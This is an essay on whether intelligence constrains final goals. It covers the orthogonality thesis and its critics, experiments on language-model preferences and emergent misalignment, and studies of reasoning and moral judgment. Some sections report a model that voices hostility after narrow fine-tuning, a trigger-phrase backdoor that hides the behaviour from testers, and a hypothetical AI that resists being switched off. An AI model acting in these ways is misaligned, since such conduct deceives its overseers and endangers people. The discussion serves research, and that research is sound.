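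Evidence can override such a presumption. If a man born on a Monday carefully arranged to die at the end of an even-numbered week, we might have to accept that he had the strange desire. Davidson's requirement also applies to a person's attitudes as a whole, so it allows for Parfit's Tuesday man, who is like everyone else except on one subject. A paperclip maximizer is a harder case, because it has only one terminal value and no human shares that value.

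### Whether a paperclip maximizer values paperclips

If we assume that a maximizer wants paperclips, we can predict much of what it will do. It will buy steel, repair its machines, and change suppliers when prices rise. Other interpretations predict its behavior less well. Suppose someone suggests that the maximizer wants to help the sick and believes that paperclips cure diseases. If we show it clinical trials in which paperclips cure nothing, it carries on as before, so the suggestion must be wrong.

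The maximizer therefore does well on two of Davidson's three counts, since its beliefs are mostly true and its plans are consistent, but it is hardly a lover of the good. Davidson later argued, in *Expressing Evaluations* (1984), that interpreters need to find some agreement about values as well as about facts. They would find some with a maximizer, which prefers working machines to broken ones and knowledge to ignorance, as people do. But these values are instrumental, and it would drop them if they stopped helping it make paperclips. Whether this is enough agreement depends on how strictly one reads Davidson, but the maximizer is easy to predict, which is a good reason to think it is enough.

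Anscombe's question is harder for the maximizer to answer. It can't say that it enjoys paperclips or finds them beautiful, because it cares about neither enjoyment nor beauty. It can say only that they are paperclips. That answer is no better than the man's answer about his mud, and Quinn would see the maximizer as just a more elaborate version of the man with the radios.

The maximizer's defender could reply that human explanations also stop somewhere. When someone says they avoid something because it hurts, other people understand and ask nothing further. But a creature that had never felt pain might find this answer as hard to understand as people find "because it's a paperclip". Anscombe's test may therefore measure how much a creature resembles the people judging it. Her supporters would answer that pain is bad whoever is judging, while a paperclip that nobody will use has nothing good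 about it. This is a claim about what is worth wanting, much like Parfit's, and Humeans will reject it for the same reasons.

The maximizer could fail the test without being irrational. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without seeing anything good in that temperature, and this is not a failure of reasoning. On Anscombe's view, a maximizer that failed the test would form accurate beliefs and choose effective means, but it would not want or value anything in the full sense, so it would not be an example of a rational agent with alien values. A Humean who thinks that valuing something is just being reliably guided by it would say that the maximizer values paperclips. Observing the maximizer can't settle this disagreement, because both sides expect the same behavior.

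## The claim that intelligence does not fix final goals

People living alongside a paperclip maximizer would want to know how capable it could become, whether or not it really valued paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis with this kind of question in mind. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) wrote that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could "in principle" have "more or less any final goal". "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, the thesis is that an agent could exist at almost every point.

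### What Bostrom claimed

Bostrom thought that people underestimate how strange a mind could be because they have met only human ones. Even two people who seem as different as the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had very similar minds compared with the full range of possible ones. An intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, because it would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, and its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay or to calculate digits of pi forever.

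The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The words "in principle" also limit the claim. Bostrom added in a note that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, whatever goal its designers choose.

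Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding. His example was a man imagined by Parfit who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom took no position on whether this man is irrational and said only that he need not be unintelligent. Parfit could therefore accept that intelligence does not fix final goals and still call the man irrational.

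Bostrom also considered that there might be objective moral facts, and that anyone who fully understands them will act on them. He thought the thesis could still be true, because a system might plan superbly but lack some ability it needs to understand these facts. Pearce's "narrow" superintelligence would be such a system.

The thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent, it may have desires strong enough to override them, or it may become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

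### Three claims with one name

People use the word "orthogonality" for at least three claims. The *possibility claim* is that highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal could exist. The *equal-ease claim* is that equally intelligent agents are equally easy to build, whatever their final goals. The *forecast* is that people are likely to build highly intelligent systems whose goals are alien or hostile to their own. The possibility claim doesn't imply the other two. For example, a full-size glass cathedral is possible, but it would be harder to build than a stone one, and it may never be built.

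Bostrom's sentence states the possibility claim. Yudkowsky has described a strong form of the thesis, on which pursuing a strange goal adds no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. This is close to the equal-ease claim, which Bostrom seems to have rejected, since he thought an AI that counts grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people move from the possibility claim to much stronger ones, partly because many take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". The author ran a poll on what the thesis implies about intelligence and terminal goals, and 14 of 16 people chose "no relationship or an extremely weak one". In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny and the wording clearly mattered,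 so the polls show at most that some readers are confused.

One argument for the forecast is that only a tiny share of possible goals is compatible with human survival, so a superintelligent system will almost certainly have a goal that isn't. This would follow if developers chose goals at random, but most want systems that people can live with. Defenders of the forecast can reply that developers may not know how to give a system the goal they want. That is a serious worry, but the evidence for it has to come from how training works rather than from the number of possible goals.

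### Armstrong's arguments

Bostrom argued for the thesis only briefly. His colleague Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version at length in *General purpose intelligence*, posted as a draft in 2012 and published in 2013. Armstrong's version excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be an idiot, and goals so complicated that the agent would need years just to check them.

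Armstrong began with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Armstrong wrote that this design works for any utility function. A commenter on the draft objected that AIXI maximizes only a signal it receives through its senses, and that making it pursue goals in the outside world would require major changes. Armstrong thanked the commenter for the correction. This matters because an agent that maximizes the reading on its paperclip counter might tamper with the counter instead of making paperclips.

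No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagined a being with vast resources that tries to design a smaller agent with the same goal as its own. Anyone who thinks that no efficient agent could have that goal must say that this designer would fail, and that a human society would fail too, even if it worked on the problem for a million years. Armstrong thought it would be extraordinary to believe this without an argument. He did not prove that the designer would succeed, but he was right that his opponents must explain why it would fail.

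Armstrong then turned to machines about as capable as people. Some designs keep the goal in a separate component, which a designer can replace. For other designs, developers could copy the goals of actual people, who include saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants". They could also go beyond those goals, because a man with a gun to his head will work hard at almost any task, and the threat doesn't make him less intelligent. Armstrong suggested building the gunman and the captive into one machine. A simple component would measure progress toward the goal and punish the intelligent part if there was too little. The machine as a whole would pursue the goal even if the intelligent part only wanted to avoid punishment, and Armstrong was interested in what a system can achieve, whatever goes on inside it.

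Opponents might accept all this and still think that every *superintelligent* system would end up with one of a few goals. Armstrong called this *convergence*. He pointed out that designers with other goals would have to try to prevent it and fail, even when they saw it coming. He also imagined an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that only answers questions accurately. A much simpler machine that wants paperclips could ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the one that produces the most paperclips. To rule out this combination, opponents would have to claim that nobody could build an oracle.

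| Armstrong's argument | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A designer with vast resources | Capable agents with almost any goal are possible. |
| Copied human goals; the gunman and the captive | If people can build AI of human ability, they can give it a very wide range of goals, with more work for some than for others. |
| The oracle | Superhuman planning can serve almost any goal. |
| Designers who resist convergence | A system's goals will probably depend on how people build it. |

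None of these arguments supports the equal-ease claim or the forecast. Adding a gunman to a machine is plainly extra work. And if goals depend on design, a superintelligent system won't automatically be either good or hostile. Armstrong stressed that the thesis partly reflected ignorance. As long as nobody knew how such systems would work, people had to allow for almost any goal, but he expected the range to narrow as AI developed.

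Another commenter suggested how convergence might happen. A system may need to be good at philosophy to improve itself beyond a certain point, and being good at philosophy may lead every system to the same goal. Designers could then prevent convergence only by giving up the extra intelligence. Armstrong replied that he was trying to show that convergence is very unlikely, not impossible, and asked why philosophical ability would have this effect. The commenter suggested that philosophers dislike arbitrariness, and that an ideal philosopher might find every goal arbitrary except pursuing pleasure and avoiding pain. This resembles Parfit's complaint about the Tuesday man, and one can likewise reply that a maximizer with no objection to arbitrary goals has no reason to drop its own.

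### Discovering moral truths

In *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to what he called the practical version of the thesis. He wrote that people who accept it can't regard education and knowledge as "instruments for moral betterment". He also found it strange that a machine would master human moral philosophy, if only to deceive people, and never use it to question its order to make paperclips. He accepted that this was possible but denied that it was trivial, so he was objecting to the forecast more than to the possibility claim.

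Knowledge can improve people without supplying their final goals. A boy who learns how much his jokes hurt a classmate may stop making them because he never wanted to hurt anyone, but a bully who learns the same thing may make more of them. So someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis can still expect education to make most people better, if most people already care somewhat about others.

Moral realists, who think that moral truths hold whatever anyone believes, can turn Aaronson's doubt into an argument:

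1. There are moral truths, for example that suffering is bad.
2. A system that can reason about anything will discover them, as it will discover the truths of mathematics.
3. A system that knows them will act on them.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent system will not turn the world into paperclips.

The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the combination of the first three steps the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) notes that the argument needs all three steps and that philosophers dispute each one. He doubts that all three are true but won't assign that a probability of zero. Even if they are true, people might not be safe. If the correct morality required maximizing pleasure, a superintelligent system might replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

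The comparison with mathematics in step 2 is less helpful than it looks. An engineer who makes an arithmetic mistake will eventually reach a contradiction or build a bridge that collapses. A mistaken view about suffering need not lead to either, as the coherent Caligula shows. If reasoning mainly removes conflicts among a thinker's existing judgments, two thinkers who start far apart may both become consistent and still disagree. Realists can answer that reasoning sometimes reveals new truths directly, but then they need to explain why the ability to plan would also bring this kind of insight.

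Step 3 faces a simpler problem. Häggström imagines a superintelligent machine that wants only to win games of Go. It could learn that killing everyone violates the Ten Commandments and carry on with its plans, because it doesn't care about the commandments. A realist will say that knowing an act is truly wrong differs from knowing that it breaks a rule on a list. Perhaps a fully rational agent would always act on the first kind of knowledge. But Bostrom's thesis is about skill at reaching goals, and the realist has not shown that this skill requires full rationality in that sense.

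### Two senses of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon suspect that warnings about AI rely on an ambiguity here. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they reconstruct the usual argument. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity.

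Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think that "intelligence" means something different in each. A system that escapes human control would need *general* intelligence, the ability to do everything human thinking does, but better. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and change them for ethical reasons. A system that greatly surpasses people in general intelligence should be able to do this too, so Müller and Cannon see no reason to assume it would keep any goal it happened to have.

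Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary, greatly improved Go program. According to those who warn about AI, the program might realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it would never realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They ask why a program that can think about its off switch wouldn't also question its goal.

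Häggström answers that the program could consider any of these thoughts but need not accept them all. Intelligence also helps a system reject false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "more important" means more important for the program's own goal, the claim that something is more important than winning is false. If the phrase means more important by some human standard, the program can accept the claim and keep playing.

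He also explains why reflection need not change a goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two by how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching would usually lead to fewer, so it doesn't switch. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI captures the maximizer and orders it to care about ecosystems. If the maximizer obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. The maximizer immediately rewrites its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

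The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer could not judge its goal by some more fundamental measure of worth. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximizer. He later conceded that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent system can have a stable final goal, which is part of what his opponents doubt.

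Häggström's reply still seems to remove the ambiguity. To get out of people's control, a machine has to be better than them at predicting, planning and persuading, which are all instrumental abilities. It doesn't have to surpass them in moral wisdom. Müller and Cannon come close to admitting this when they grant that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage. They are right, however, that one can't define superintelligence as surpassing humans at everything, including ethics, and then assume that such a system would ignore ethics.

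### Revising final goals

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig goes further than Müller and Cannon and tries to show how a general intelligence would come to change its goal. Häggström used the usual argument that it would not, which Totschnig calls the "finality argument". According to this argument, an agent judges a change of goal by its current goal, so the change nearly always looks bad. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) objects that this treats an agent's goal as separate from its understanding of the world.

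His first point is that as an AI learns more, it may reinterpret what its goal means in ways that nobody could predict. A maximizer that has used up all the paper in the universe, and everyone who might have used a paperclip, has to decide whether the bent wires it makes still count as paperclips. Exact specifications don't remove the problem, because scientific terms depend on theories that may turn out to be wrong. Someone whose instructions mentioned "phlogiston", a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, would have to decide what to do after learning that it doesn't exist.

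This is a good objection to the hope that designers can write down a goal once and rely on it forever. But it doesn't suggest that the goal will become more humane. For example, the paperclip maximizer might decide that bent wires only count as paperclips if there is paper for them to hold, and then fill the universe with paper as well.

Totschnig also argues that a general intelligence would know what goals are, and so would understand that a goal has authority only if some higher value supports it. It would then keep the goal its designers gave it only if it found such a value. Many people do look for values that support their goals, but an agent can understand that humans do this without doing it itself. Totschnig assumes that an agent drops a goal once it finds nothing that supports it, which is roughly what Korsgaard failed to establish about the maximizer.

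In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), the computer scientist Louise Dennis agrees with part of this for a more practical reason. Dennis points out that the finality argument describes an agent that always calculates correctly which action best serves its goal. No real system can do this, because real systems have imperfect models of the world and limited time. A real system may therefore take a step that changes its goal without foreseeing the change. Systems that use shortcuts instead of strictly maximizing expected utility might even change their goals deliberately.

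Dennis doesn't think a system needs to revise its final goal to be autonomous. A machine whose fixed final goal was the good of humanity might make paperclips until there were enough, then turn to something more useful. Most people would call that machine autonomous. An observer who saw only the switch might wrongly conclude that the machine had given up a final goal.

### Values that depend on intelligence

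Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) rejects treating intelligence and values as separate axes. Taylor, an AI researcher, disagrees with both the strong form of orthogonality and the opposite view, that all minds approach the same goal as they become more intelligent. She calls the relation between values and intelligence "oblique". On her view, an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which intelligence doesn't affect.

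One of her examples is that an animal needs a fairly complex brain to live a social life, so simpler animals are unlikely to have the values of social ones. Likewise, a creature that can't do mathematics won't value an elegant proof as a mathematician does.

When an agent's understanding of the world changes, it can also become unclear what its values apply to. Taylor compares this to discovering that a house has more rooms than one thought, connected in different ways. If the new plan only added detail, the old one would carry over easily. But scientific revolutions often change the basic concepts, so someone who valued a thing under the old description has to choose what counts as the same thing under the new one. Taylor thinks this choice is partly a matter of preference, and concludes that today's human values could not survive unchanged in a superintelligent mind.

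A commenter replied that the weak form of the thesis survives, because an arbitrarily intelligent agent could still have any coherent utility function over an accurate picture of the world. Taylor's argument doesn't rule this out, and she agrees that something like a paperclip maximizer seems possible. Her argument is stronger against the equal-ease claim, because if some values require certain abilities, or tend to break down when an agent learns more, then some combinations of intelligence and goals will be much harder to produce than others.

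Suppose, for example, that a developer trains a program to finish a long video game and rewards it only for finishing. An untrained program almost never gets that far, so it receives no reward and learns nothing. Developers therefore often reward smaller achievements, such as exploring or collecting tools. A program trained this way may finish more games than one rewarded only for finishing, even though it has learned to pursue something slightly different from what its developer wanted.

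### Agents without final goals

All the arguments so far assume that an intelligent agent has final goals. *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay by Peli Grietzer in the online magazine The Gradient, denies that rational people have them. Grietzer thinks people act rationally when their actions fit a *practice*, such as mathematics, friendship or a craft. A practice has its own standards of excellence, and acting well by those standards tends to make more excellent action possible.

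Grietzer's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who wrote that the best mathematics belongs to a larger story and leads to more good mathematics. A mathematician who works in this spirit promotes mathematical excellence by doing excellent mathematics. She isn't producing theorems simply as a means to something else, or performing a ritual for its own sake. Grietzer calls this pattern "promote x x-ingly" and also applies it to morality. On his view, caring about kindness means promoting it kindly, which excludes bullying people into being kind.

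In Grietzer's view, the distinction between terminal and instrumental values often doesn't fit how people think. Someone who defends research in quantum physics may mention the technology it made possible, without meaning that the technology is the only reason the research is worthwhile. A person who sorted values into ends and means would treat a thing's usefulness as a reason to doubt that it was valuable in itself, but Grietzer thinks people reasonably treat it as a sign that the thing belongs to a thriving whole.

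This is a plausible description of friendship and mathematics, and it suggests that asking people for a list of terminal values may misrepresent what they care about. But it doesn't refute the possibility claim. Grietzer accepts that agents that maximize some quantity may be a natural kind, and he argues that agents guided by practices are too. His formula also fits practices few people would admire. Feuding families promote feuding by feuding, since each skillful act of revenge makes the next more likely. So giving up final goals would not by itself rule out alien or cruel aims.

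A reader of The Gradient's *The reasonable effectiveness of virtue* objected in a comment that the essay criticizes people who impose outside standards on a practice, but would impose human practices on machines, whatever practices might be natural to them.

### Preferences in larger models

Experiments on existing systems, mostly *language models*, can test some of these claims. These models learn by predicting enormous amounts of text and are then trained further to answer questions or carry out tasks. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, on topics such as money, human lives and the future of AI, and repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

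The researchers then looked for a utility function that would account for each model's answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, they gave every outcome an average utility and a spread around it. If outcome x usually has a higher utility than outcome y, the model should usually choose x. They compared how well these utilities accounted for the answers of models with different scores on a standard knowledge test.

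More capable models had more coherent preferences. They were more decisive, and their preferences were less often circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the patterns tested were circular. These models also tended to value a gamble at roughly the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require. When the researchers asked open questions instead of offering a choice, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

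The preferences were coherent but not admirable. The answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Probably few people who wrote its training texts would endorse that rate, and its developers presumably didn't intend it. The result fits the Humean point that coherent preferences can be about anything. It is weaker as evidence of what GPT-4o cares about, because the method forces a choice between outcomes and then calculates an exchange rate that the model never stated. A person rushed through hundreds of such questions might also reveal rates that they would reject on reflection.

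The utilities of different models also became more alike as the models became more capable. This could be because intelligence leads to shared values, but Mazeika and colleagues suggested that a likely cause is that large models learn from much the same text. Students who read the same textbook will agree more as they learn it better, whether or not the textbook is right. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need capable systems that learned from very different material, or that agreed on a moral view most of their training texts reject.

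### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Another way to test the link between intelligence and goals is to see how much effort it takes to change a capable model's behavior. Jan Betley and colleagues did this by accident in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They briefly trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. None of the examples mentioned morality or AI.

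The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it would wish for and what it thought about humans and AI. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the model's rate was about 6 percent.

A copy of GPT-4o trained on secure code stayed harmless. So did a copy trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code was identical, so the model must have responded to what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. All the copies started from the same model and received similar amounts of training, so a difference in general intelligence is unlikely to have caused the hostile answers.

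When Betley and colleagues published the work in *Nature* in January 2026, they reported that the more capable GPT-4.1 gave such answers about half the time after the same kind of training, so greater capability evidently didn't protect it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues also produced the effect in small models, with only half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), by training them on bad medical advice and similar material.

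These experiments support a modest version of the possibility claim, since the same level of ability can go with very different conduct. They also count against the equal-ease claim. In a follow-up, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Anna Soligo, Turner and colleagues tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but behave well otherwise. Ordinary training on the bad advice made the model behave badly in general. To prevent this, they had to add a penalty for changing its behavior on other subjects. The general change was also more stable and took a smaller adjustment to the model. At least in these systems, conduct in one area is tied to conduct in others, much as Taylor would expect.

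Well-intentioned developers may not notice which training data will have such effects. A screen that looked only for hostile statements, for example, would probably have passed the insecure code. This gives the forecast a little support, but Betley's team chose code with security holes on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often developers would cause such effects by accident.

Comparisons between finished products are harder to interpret. Suppose one company's model cheated on 5 percent of its tasks and a rival's cheated on 50 percent. If the two were equally capable, ability alone could not explain the gap. But products usually differ in ability, and a company may put more work into the conduct of its most capable models. So even if more capable models cheated less, their ability might not be the cause.

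### Human text and hidden goals

Language models learn from human writing. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this as a reason for hope. It accepts that the orthogonality thesis is logically possible but argues that it is almost certainly wrong as a prediction about superintelligent systems descended from language models, because such systems will have human values deep in their structure.

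Training on human writing probably makes some goals more likely than others. It would be surprising if a language model's only goal concerned the number of sand grains on Boracay. But human writing also describes tyrants, swindlers and murderers, and Betley's model seems to have drawn on that material when it praised slavery. Learning from people makes a system's values less alien but doesn't ensure that they are good. A model that condemns cruelty also provides little evidence that intelligence discovers moral truths, since its training text contains countless condemnations of cruelty.

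Terminal values are also difficult to infer from conduct in a test. An agent that cheats may do so because training rewarded high scores, because it misunderstood the task, or because it wants something that a high score would bring. Good conduct is just as ambiguous. In another of their experiments, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular trigger phrase. The model then gave hostile answers to ordinary questions when the phrase was present and harmless ones otherwise, so testers who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

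The shopper who stopped wanting the car keys once they could no longer get him chocolate suggests a better test. Researchers could change what a system believes its behavior will lead to. If the system stops cheating once it believes that nobody will record its score, it was probably cheating for the score. If it keeps cheating whatever it believes, it may value the cheating itself, or it may just have a habit that no longer serves any goal.

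## Evidence from people: reasoning ability and moral aversion

Researchers can retrain a language model and see whether its conduct changes while its abilities stay the same. With people, they mostly have to compare good reasoners with bad ones, or people who feel ordinary moral aversions with people who don't. DonGeddis predicted that good and bad reasoners would differ in their aversions, since he expected people who separate logic from emotion to give up their aversion to infanticide. Korsgaard and Smith suggest that people with and without moral aversions would differ in how well they reason, because on their views someone who cares nothing for other people has failed to reason well.

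Psychologists often measure reasoning with the *Cognitive Reflection Test* (CRT), which Shane Frederick published in 2005. It consists of three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

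The usual interpretation is that high scorers stop to check their first answer. They also tend to resist logical fallacies, make better forecasts and believe less in the paranormal, so the test measures something close to what Yudkowsky hoped to detect in skeptics. But checking may not be what makes the difference. Baron, Scott and colleagues (2015) found in *Why does the Cognitive Reflection Test (sometimes) predict utilitarian moral judgment* that similar puzzles without a tempting wrong answer can predict moral judgments just as well. A high score may therefore reflect general ability, or a habit of thinking carefully from the start.

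### Reflection and sibling incest

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people condemn incest between consenting adults because of a flash of revulsion, and look for reasons only afterwards. If so, a habit of private reflection should make little difference to their verdict. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, tested this prediction on 572 American adults recruited online.

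Participants read about Dave and Laura, a brother and sister in their last year of college, who sometimes hide and kiss each other passionately on the mouth. They also read about a man who wears silk pajamas to the office, a student who sells fake concert tickets, and a poor man who finds a rich man's wallet and returns it without the cash. They rated how wrong each act was on a 100-point scale. Then they imagined a foreign country where everyone agreed such behavior was fine, and said whether the act would still be wrong for someone who grew up and lived there. Royzman and his colleagues took "still wrong" to mean that a participant saw the act as a moral wrong, not just a breach of custom. Participants took the CRT at the end.

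| Act | Average wrongness (0–100) | Said it would still be wrong in the other country | Correlation between "still wrong" and CRT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing pajamas to work | 57 | 20% | −0.14 |
| Siblings kissing | 82 | 64% | −0.17 |
| Keeping the cash from the wallet | 76 | 65% | −0.06 |
| Selling fake tickets | 93 | 84% | 0.00 |

A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two things show no tendency to rise or fall together. People who solved more puzzles were a little less likely to think the kissing or the pajamas would be wrong in a country that accepted them. They were no more lenient about fraud, and the correlation for the wallet was too weak to distinguish from chance.

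The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for age, sex, political views and how closely people attend to their bodily feelings. With those controls, each extra puzzle a participant solved was associated with 26% lower odds of answering "still wrong" about the kissing. In a second study of 126 people, the researchers also controlled for education and for views on abortion and homosexuality. There, each extra puzzle was associated with 43% lower odds, though a sample of that size gives a less precise estimate.

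But the effect is small. A correlation of −0.17 accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in people's answers. The first study's figures imply that roughly 73 percent of participants who solved no puzzles thought the kissing would still be wrong in the other country, compared with 52 percent of those who solved all three. The same calculation gives average wrongness ratings of about 88 for the first group and 75 for the second, so even the best reasoners, as a group, strongly condemned the kissing.

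Political views predicted the answers about as well as the CRT did. Liberals were less likely than conservatives to answer "still wrong" about the kissing (a correlation of −0.18), but unlike high scorers on the CRT, they were also more lenient about fraud. Liberals and conservatives scored about equally well on the puzzles.

Royzman and colleagues think that reflective people are better at setting aside their society's customs, and so at noticing which acts would be harmless without them. On this account, two people with the same values can disagree about incest because one applies those values more carefully. The data fit this account, but people who are good at puzzles may also care less about sexual custom for its own sake, which could also explain the correlation. The researchers controlled for some such attitudes, but a correlation can't rule out all the others.

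An experiment gives more direct evidence that reasoning can affect moral verdicts. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, gave participants a story about consensual sibling incest with either a strong or a weak argument in its defense. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved to prevent inbreeding, which was not a danger here because the siblings used contraception. The weak argument was that their lovemaking would add to the love in the world. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only if they had extra time to think before answering.

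Neither result shows that good reasoners would defend infanticide. Killing a baby has a victim, so it is more like fraud than like wearing pajamas to work, and reflection made no difference to what people thought of fraud. DonGeddis could answer that an infant's interests count for little more than a pet's, but he would need a separate argument for that, because being good at puzzles doesn't show it.

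### Killing one person to save several

Most research on reasoning and morality uses *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which someone can save several people only by harming one. In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. As many as 90 percent of people reject pushing him. Psychologists call the decision to push "utilitarian", after the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. People can choose to push without accepting the theory or having heard of it.

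The psychologist Joshua Greene, one of Paxton's co-authors, attributes the answers to two processes. An automatic emotional response makes people recoil from pushing the man, while slower reasoning leads them to compare one death with five. This predicts that people who reason more will choose to push more often. In another experiment, Paxton and colleagues tried to make some participants more reflective by giving them the CRT before a set of dilemmas. These participants gave more utilitarian answers, especially if they had done well on the CRT.

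Later researchers, including a team with both Paxton and Greene, have had trouble reproducing such effects. One possible reason is that solving a few puzzles doesn't make people much more reflective. Asking people directly for their reasons may even push them the other way. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports an experiment in which thinking about the reasons for a choice made people more sensitive to moral rules but not to consequences.

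Studies that compare people, instead of trying to change them, have also disagreed, perhaps partly because the question is ambiguous. A person who says that pushing the man is acceptable might mean that the bystander must do it or only that he may. *Are thoughtful people more utilitarian?* (Royzman, Landy and Leeman, 2015) separated these answers and found that people with high CRT scores tended to regard the sacrifice as optional. High scorers were no more likely than others to give the strict utilitarian answer, that the bystander must push, and no more willing to do it themselves. People with less empathic concern, meaning sympathy for others in trouble, were more willing.

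*Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest set of studies. The researchers first compared answers to ordinary sacrificial dilemmas with scores on a logic test, the CRT and questionnaires about thinking style. Data from more than 1,200 people were also inconclusive. The researchers suspected that the dilemmas were at fault, because people who answer alike for different reasons get the same score.

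### Two routes to the same answer

A man might push the stranger because he cares about the five workers, or because killing someone doesn't trouble him. In *The mismeasure of morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) looked for the second kind of person among 208 students, who answered 14 dilemmas and rated their agreement with statements such as "I like to see fist-fights". Utilitarian answers correlated with psychopathic traits (0.38), a manipulative and cynical outlook (0.35), and the feeling that life is meaningless (0.21).

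One dilemma comes closer to infanticide. Villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a baby crying, and the participant must decide whether to smother the baby. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to do so (a correlation of 0.26). The baby would probably die anyway, so accepting its death is very different from accepting what DonGeddis proposed. But the result shows that willingness to kill a baby for a good reason can be associated with callousness as well as with careful thought.

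In *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2015), Kahane, Everett and colleagues asked whether people who would sacrifice one person to save five care more about humanity in general. In a study of 194 people, those who gave more utilitarian answers also had more psychopathic traits and were more lenient about offenses such as padding an expense account. Concern for the greater good can't easily explain that leniency, since lying about expenses doesn't save lives.

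In a second study, 283 people imagined receiving a $100 bonus and said how much of it they would give to a charity for people in poor countries. Those who gave more utilitarian answers offered slightly less. They were also more likely to agree that an action is irrational unless it serves one's own interests. When the researchers controlled for psychopathic traits, more utilitarian answers were linked to neither smaller nor larger donations.

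These results and the idea that reflection leads people to the same answers can both be true, although they seem to conflict. The psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced a method called *process dissociation* for separating the two routes in moral dilemmas. It compares harms that would do great good with similar harms that would do little. For example, participants say whether scientists may kill animals to develop a lifesaving drug, and whether they may do so to develop a skin cream. Concern for outcomes inclines people to accept the first and reject the second, while aversion to harm inclines them to reject both.

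Let U be the probability that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer. When it doesn't, let D be the probability that aversion to harm decides it. If neither does, the method assumes that the person accepts the harm. Then:

P(reject | the harm does little good) = U + (1 − U)D

P(reject | the harm does great good) = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second line by 1 − U gives D. The table shows this calculation for two imaginary people who accept the same share of useful sacrifices.

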